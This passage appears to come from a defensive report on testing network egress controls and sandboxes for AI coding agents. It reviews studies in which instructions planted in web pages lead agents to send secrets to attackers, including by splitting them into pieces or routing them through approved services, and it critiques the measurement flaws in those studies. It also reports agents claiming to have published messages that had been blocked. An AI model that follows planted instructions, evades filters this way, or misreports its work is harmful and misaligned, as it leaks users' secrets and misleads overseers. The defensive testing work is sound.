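A filter that passed last week may not be running today, so the company needs to run a short version of the test at the start of every task. The benchmark in *Permission Denied* does this with three kinds of probe. Some confirm that each restriction blocks what it should. Others check whether the restrictions can be bypassed, for instance by connecting to a numeric address or starting a nested shell. The rest confirm that permitted operations still work. If a required probe fails, the software discards the sandbox before the agent starts.

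*Arctic-SWE* (2026), which describes a system for training coding agents, reports a narrower check. Each sandbox tries to connect to three addresses where cloud servers obtain credentials, and the run fails if any of them answers. This is quick but wouldn't detect an open route to the rest of the internet. Companies can also look at existing test suites. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes one called SandboxEval, which checks whether a framework for testing AI models allows data leaks, unauthorised file changes or unwanted network access.

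GitLab has published the check that it runs for its own Duo agents, which use the same sandbox library as Claude Code. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, the check works as follows:

1. The runner, which is the machine that executes the job, looks for the sandbox program.
2. If it finds the program, it writes a settings file that includes the permitted domains.
3. It tests whether it can create a sandbox with the privileges it has.
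4. If the test succeeds, the agent runs in the sandbox. If the test fails or the program is missing, the agent runs without a sandbox and the job log shows a warning.

In the last case, the domain lists have no effect, and the agent can reach anything the runner can reach. An administrator can require the sandbox, so that the job fails instead. GitLab warns that even this doesn't guarantee isolation if a project supplies its own container image or setup script. GitLab only checks that a command called `srt` is present, and the image or script can determine what that command does.

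A probe that tries to reach the company's receiver would detect a sandbox that exists but doesn't filter. It should run from outside the project's control, or the project could replace it too. GitLab also suggests restricting outbound traffic on the runner's host or network, which limits the agent even if the sandbox never starts.

GitLab's *Security considerations* explains that the setup script runs outside the sandbox and can read the access tokens of whoever started the job. Anyone who can edit the project's agent settings can therefore influence what runs with another user's tokens. The company should repeat the outbound tests from the setup script, with a marked token in place of the real one.

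### Confirming that permitted work succeeds

A filter that blocks too much gives developers a reason to turn it off. In June 2026, GitLab's agents failed to start in projects that used the default configuration with the sandbox on. Projects with custom setups were not affected. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) traces the failure to a configuration change and to the sandbox's proxy, which didn't support WebSocket connections, which stay open for messages in both directions. A test that started one ordinary task with the default settings would have caught the problem.

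Testing a filter doesn't always require an agent. Before running any models, *Permission Denied* replayed the known solution to each of its 89 coding tasks under the strict policy. The solutions to 50 tasks still worked. The researchers found new solutions for 32 of the others and judged the last seven impossible under the policy. When agents later attempted the 50 tasks whose known solutions still worked, the policy barely changed their success rate (73.8% to 71.8%). On the 32 tasks that needed new solutions, the rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%.

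Our company can do something similar by repeating the installation, build and test steps for several bugs it has already fixed, this time behind the new filter and without paying for model calls. If these steps work, the agent will probably be able to do similar tasks. The policy in *Permission Denied* also restricted files and system privileges, so replaying old work tests the whole environment, not only the network rules.

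The company should confirm at the receiving end that permitted requests arrived, rather than rely on the agent's report. Singh and Srinivasa tried a rule that allowed the agent to publish only four exact messages. It blocked both attacks, but also both legitimate uploads, because the agent had written the characters for a line break instead of an actual line break. After each of the four refusals, the agent reported that it had published the message. A revised rule that accepted either form of line break allowed both legitimate uploads and still blocked both attacks.

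### Signals to watch in service

Tests cover only the routes that someone listed, so the company also has to monitor the agent in normal use. GitLab recommends alerts for four kinds of unusual traffic at a package proxy: connections that stay open, bulk outbound transfers, repeated requests for packages that don't exist, and calls to administrative functions. The table adds three signals that suit the company's design.

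| Signal | What it may indicate | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked request to an unfamiliar host | A planted instruction, or an agent looking for another route | A missing entry on the allowlist |
| Connection that stays open | Remote control by an outsider | A long answer from the model |
| Unusual outbound volume | Source code leaving in bulk | Model calls that include large files |
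| Repeated requests for missing packages | Probing of the package service | A misspelled dependency |
| Administrative call | An attempt to take over the proxy or package service | None, since the agent never needs one |
| Outbound traffic that didn't pass through the proxy | A way around the filter | None in this design |
| A marked secret in a request to an outside service other than the model | An agent or program sending data it shouldn't | A test in progress |

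The last signal works only if the company leaves a marked secret in the virtual machine during real tasks, which takes almost no effort. Any request that contains the secret deserves investigation, except for model calls, which may contain it because the agent read the file it is in during ordinary work.

Blocked requests are the noisiest signal because agents tend to retry them, as *Permission Denied* found. If every block raised an alert, people would soon learn to ignore the alerts. It makes more sense to group blocks by task and host, and alert someone when an agent tries a host that no earlier task has requested. GitLab's *Configurable network isolation and user notifications for Duo Agent platform* describes a plan to show users blocked attempts so that they can adjust their settings. In our example, a developer who allowed every blocked host might permit the stranger's server, so reviewers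 should find out why the agent requested a host before allowing it.

Someone also has to act on the alarm. OpenAI's staff received one about the agents in Artifactory on 27 June and let the run continue. Administrative calls and traffic that has bypassed the proxy have no legitimate use here, so our company can have the host stop the virtual machine automatically when it detects either, and investigate afterwards.

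### Silent Egress

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), a study from eBay, reports the experiment that most directly compares network controls with other defenses. It tested an agent that summarises web pages and had a tool for making web requests. When the user supplied a link, the software fetched the page and gave its text to the model. The page contained an instruction to send a secret to the attacker's server.

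The model was Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer. The instruction appeared in the page's title, description, body or link text, and it asked for the secret either whole or in pieces. The agent reached the page directly or through redirects. The researchers tested each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

At least one request reached the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%), including 238 of the 240 runs in which the instruction asked for the secret in one piece. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer contained no sign of the theft, so checking only the answers would have missed them. This is a strong reason to use a receiver.

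The server received nothing in 120 control runs with harmless pages, which shows that stray traffic didn't inflate the results. The control runs show little else, because a model that had never seen the server's address was unlikely to contact it by accident.

The 88.1% figure is weak evidence about the risk from current products. Lan and colleagues describe their setup as favourable to the attacker, because the secret was already in the model's input, the model had almost no safety instructions, and the software passed on the page's hidden text in full. However, they also suggest reading their success rates as a lower bound, because their instructions were simple. Results also vary by model. In Nakibly and Babo's replay of real attacks from GitHub, four of five recent models never followed a planted instruction. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026)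 also reports large differences between the seven models it tested in a web application where an attacker could try to make the server send requests. A success rate measured on one model therefore doesn't reliably predict the rate for another.

### Sharding and Leak@k

Sharding means splitting a secret into pieces and sending each in its own request, so a filter that checks one request at a time never has the whole secret to check. *Silent Egress* asked the agent to split the secret into four pieces in half of its runs. The agent did this less reliably, and a request reached the attacker in 185 of 240 runs (77%).

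To measure how visible the secret was, the researchers defined Leak@k as the share of all runs in which at least one of the first k requests contained sensitive data:

Leak@k = (runs with sensitive data in requests 1 to k) / (all runs)

A piece of the secret counts as sensitive data under this definition. The table gives the results.

| Method | Leak@1 | Leak@3 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole secret | 96.7% | 96.7% |
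| Four pieces | 26.3% | 15.8% |

The second row can't be right. The first request is one of the first three, so every run that counts towards Leak@1 must also count towards Leak@3. Leak@3 therefore can't be lower than Leak@1. But 63 runs counted towards Leak@1 and only 38 towards Leak@3, so at least 25 runs are missing from the Leak@3 count.

The 26.3% is also hard to interpret. Requests reached the attacker in 185 of these runs, but the researchers counted sensitive data in the first request of only 63. Most of the first requests may have contained no part of the secret, which would mean the attack was largely failing. Or the attack may have worked, and the scoring program didn't recognise the pieces. Lan and colleagues treat the 73% drop in Leak@1 as evidence that sharding hides a theft, but only the second explanation would support that.

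It would be more useful to know how often the attacker received all four pieces. The researchers define this as the completion rate, but don't report it among their results. Their worked example also leaves out the last four characters of a 20-character key, because it divides the key into four pieces of four characters.

Sharding is still a problem for content inspection. Our proxy could search for pieces of the access key as well as the whole key, but very short pieces would cause too many false alarms. If the proxy looked for any four consecutive characters of the key, about one Git commit ID in 60 would match by chance. With eight characters, about one in five million would match. An attacker could then evade the check by sending the key in pieces of at most seven characters, which would take at least five requests, or by encoding the key.

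### What the defense results show

Lan and colleagues then tested eight defensive setups against the attack that had worked every time, in which the instruction was in the page's body and the secret was sent whole. The table shows their results as counts out of 30 runs.

| Defense | Agent tried to send data | Request reached the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 20 | 20 |
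| Labels marking web content as untrusted | 30 | 30 |
| Rules and labels together | 17 | 17 |
| Domain allowlist | 30 | 0 |
| "Redirect detection" | 25 | 0 |
| Keyword filter | 7 | 0 |
| Entropy filter | 0 | 0 |
| All of the above | 0 | 0 |

The allowlist produced the clearest results. The model tried to send the secret in every run, and the allowlist blocked every attempt. With the best prompt-based defense, the secret still leaked in 57% of runs. These results support using a control that doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

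But the test of the allowlist was easy, because the researchers deliberately chose a server clearly outside the four permitted domains. The result shows that the software enforced its list, but not what would happen if the attacker could receive data through a permitted service, as in Rehberger's attack through Anthropic's own API. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could use compromised sites or redirects on trusted domains, but did not test this.

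A tester who sees no leaks in 30 independent runs can rule out only leak rates above about 9.5%, with 95% confidence. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing no leaks would be (1 − p)^30, which is 5% when p is about 9.5%. Ruling out rates above 1% at the same confidence would take 299 runs without a leak.

An allowlist that refuses a hostname once should refuse it every time, so thirty requests to the same server mostly test one case. Our company would learn more about a fixed rule like this from one attempt on each of thirty different routes. It should save repeated runs for questions that involve chance, such as how often the agent follows a planted instruction.

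The results for the other filters are much weaker. As the paper describes it, "redirect detection" blocks numeric addresses, certain domain endings, and paths containing words such as "collect", but doesn't examine redirects. The paper's sample attack sends its data to a path named "collect". If the tests used the same path, the attacker could probably have avoided the filter by renaming the path.

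The keyword and entropy filters should not affect how often the agent tries to send data, because they check a request only after the model has produced it and the model cannot detect them. Yet the agent tried in all 30 runs without a filter, in seven with the keyword filter, and in none with the entropy filter. These differences are far too large to be chance. Either something else must have changed between the tests, or the software counted attempts differently.

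Lan and colleagues suggest that the keyword filter missed the secret because the model sometimes encoded it. But an encoded secret would have passed the filter and reached the attacker, and none did. They also suggest that the model avoided random-looking text while the entropy filter was active, but they don't explain how it could have known the filter was active. The entropy filter had nothing to block, so its result of zero doesn't show whether it works.

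A quick calculation suggests that the filter might miss a hexadecimal key like ours. The filter only flags values that score above 4 bits per character, and a hexadecimal key can't score higher than 4. The sample key in the paper scores about 3.85, so it would pass too.

### Tests that include a permitted service

Singh and Srinivasa tested the case that *Silent Egress* left out, in which the attacker instructs the agent to send the secret to an approved service. Their coding agent sometimes had to upload a status report to such a service. In some setups, the sandbox had no network access, and a program outside it, called a mediator, sent approved requests for the agent. The table shows the results of the larger of their two main experiments, which had 300 runs.

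| Setup | Attack runs that leaked the secret (of 36) | Harmless runs completed (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 6 | 24 |
| Destination check on tool calls | 4 | 24 |
| Sandbox without a network | 0 | 12 |
| Sandbox, with a mediator that checks destinations | 4 | 24 |
| The same, and the mediator also looks for lines from secret files | 2 | 24 |

Cutting off the network stopped every leak but also caused all 12 harmless runs that needed the network to fail. The mediator let those runs succeed again, but the leaks to the approved service returned. Checking the destination couldn't prevent these leaks because the destination was approved.

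Searching for complete lines from secret files cut the number of leaks from four to two. Both remaining leaks came from one task, in which the agent sent the secret's value without the name that came before it in the file. Our company should therefore register the value of each secret by itself, not the line that contains it.

Singh and Srinivasa repeated the experiment on a smaller scale with SafeAgents, an existing program that checks tool calls, and OpenShell, which provides the sandbox. Again, a mediator that checked only destinations delivered the legitimate reports and, in two attack runs, an encoded copy of the whole secrets file.

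This second experiment also shows how a test can give a defense too much credit. SafeAgents asked a language model to judge 18 requests. In 12 cases the judge reached its output limit before giving a verdict, and SafeAgents blocked the request as a precaution. Counting every blocked request as the judge's decision would have credited it with 12 verdicts it never gave, so Singh and Srinivasa left those runs unscored. With a higher limit, the judge ruled to block all 18 requests.

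Benchmarks can also make a defense look worse than it is. *NOMOS* (2026) tested rules for tool calls on AgentDojo, the set of simulated office tasks used to test CaMeL and FIDES. In the Slack tasks with a Llama model, AgentDojo counted 10.5% of attacks as successful, but no malicious action had run. It sometimes counts an attempted action as a success even if the defense blocked it. A reader comparing published rates needs to know whether each one counts attempts, actions that ran, or data that reached the attacker.

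### What the experiments leave out

Singh and Srinivasa used one small model and a few dozen tasks they wrote themselves, and they ran each task only twice in each setup. Their results prove that a permitted service can carry a secret past a destination check, but can't show how often this would happen with a stronger model. *Silent Egress* has the same limitation. *Permission Denied* tested twelve recent combinations of model and agent software behind an allowlist, but measured only how well they did their work, not whether they leaked anything.

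None of these experiments included an adaptive attacker, who studies each failure and tries something else. NVIDIA's red team adapted its attacks and found them much harder to carry out under a tight allowlist than with open access, but published no success rates. The SNOOP tests used recent models and an attacker who learned from each of the agent's choices. But that attacker already had a site the agents could visit, so the results don't show how much an allowlist would have helped.

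There is also little information about what happens outside tests. Nakibly and Babo counted attacks on GitHub, not successful thefts. Anthropic's six runs came from tests of hacking ability, and the reports from Noma, Radware and PromptArmor describe attacks by their own researchers. None of these sources shows how often deployed agents leak data or how much an egress filter reduces that rate. Companies that notice a leak may have good reasons not to publish it, and many leaks would leave no trace in the agent's answer.

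A better experiment would give the same recent agent the same tasks under several network policies, from open access to a short allowlist with path rules. The attacker would have accounts on the permitted services and could revise the attack after each failure. The researchers would count what reached the attacker's servers and accounts, and report it alongside the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed.
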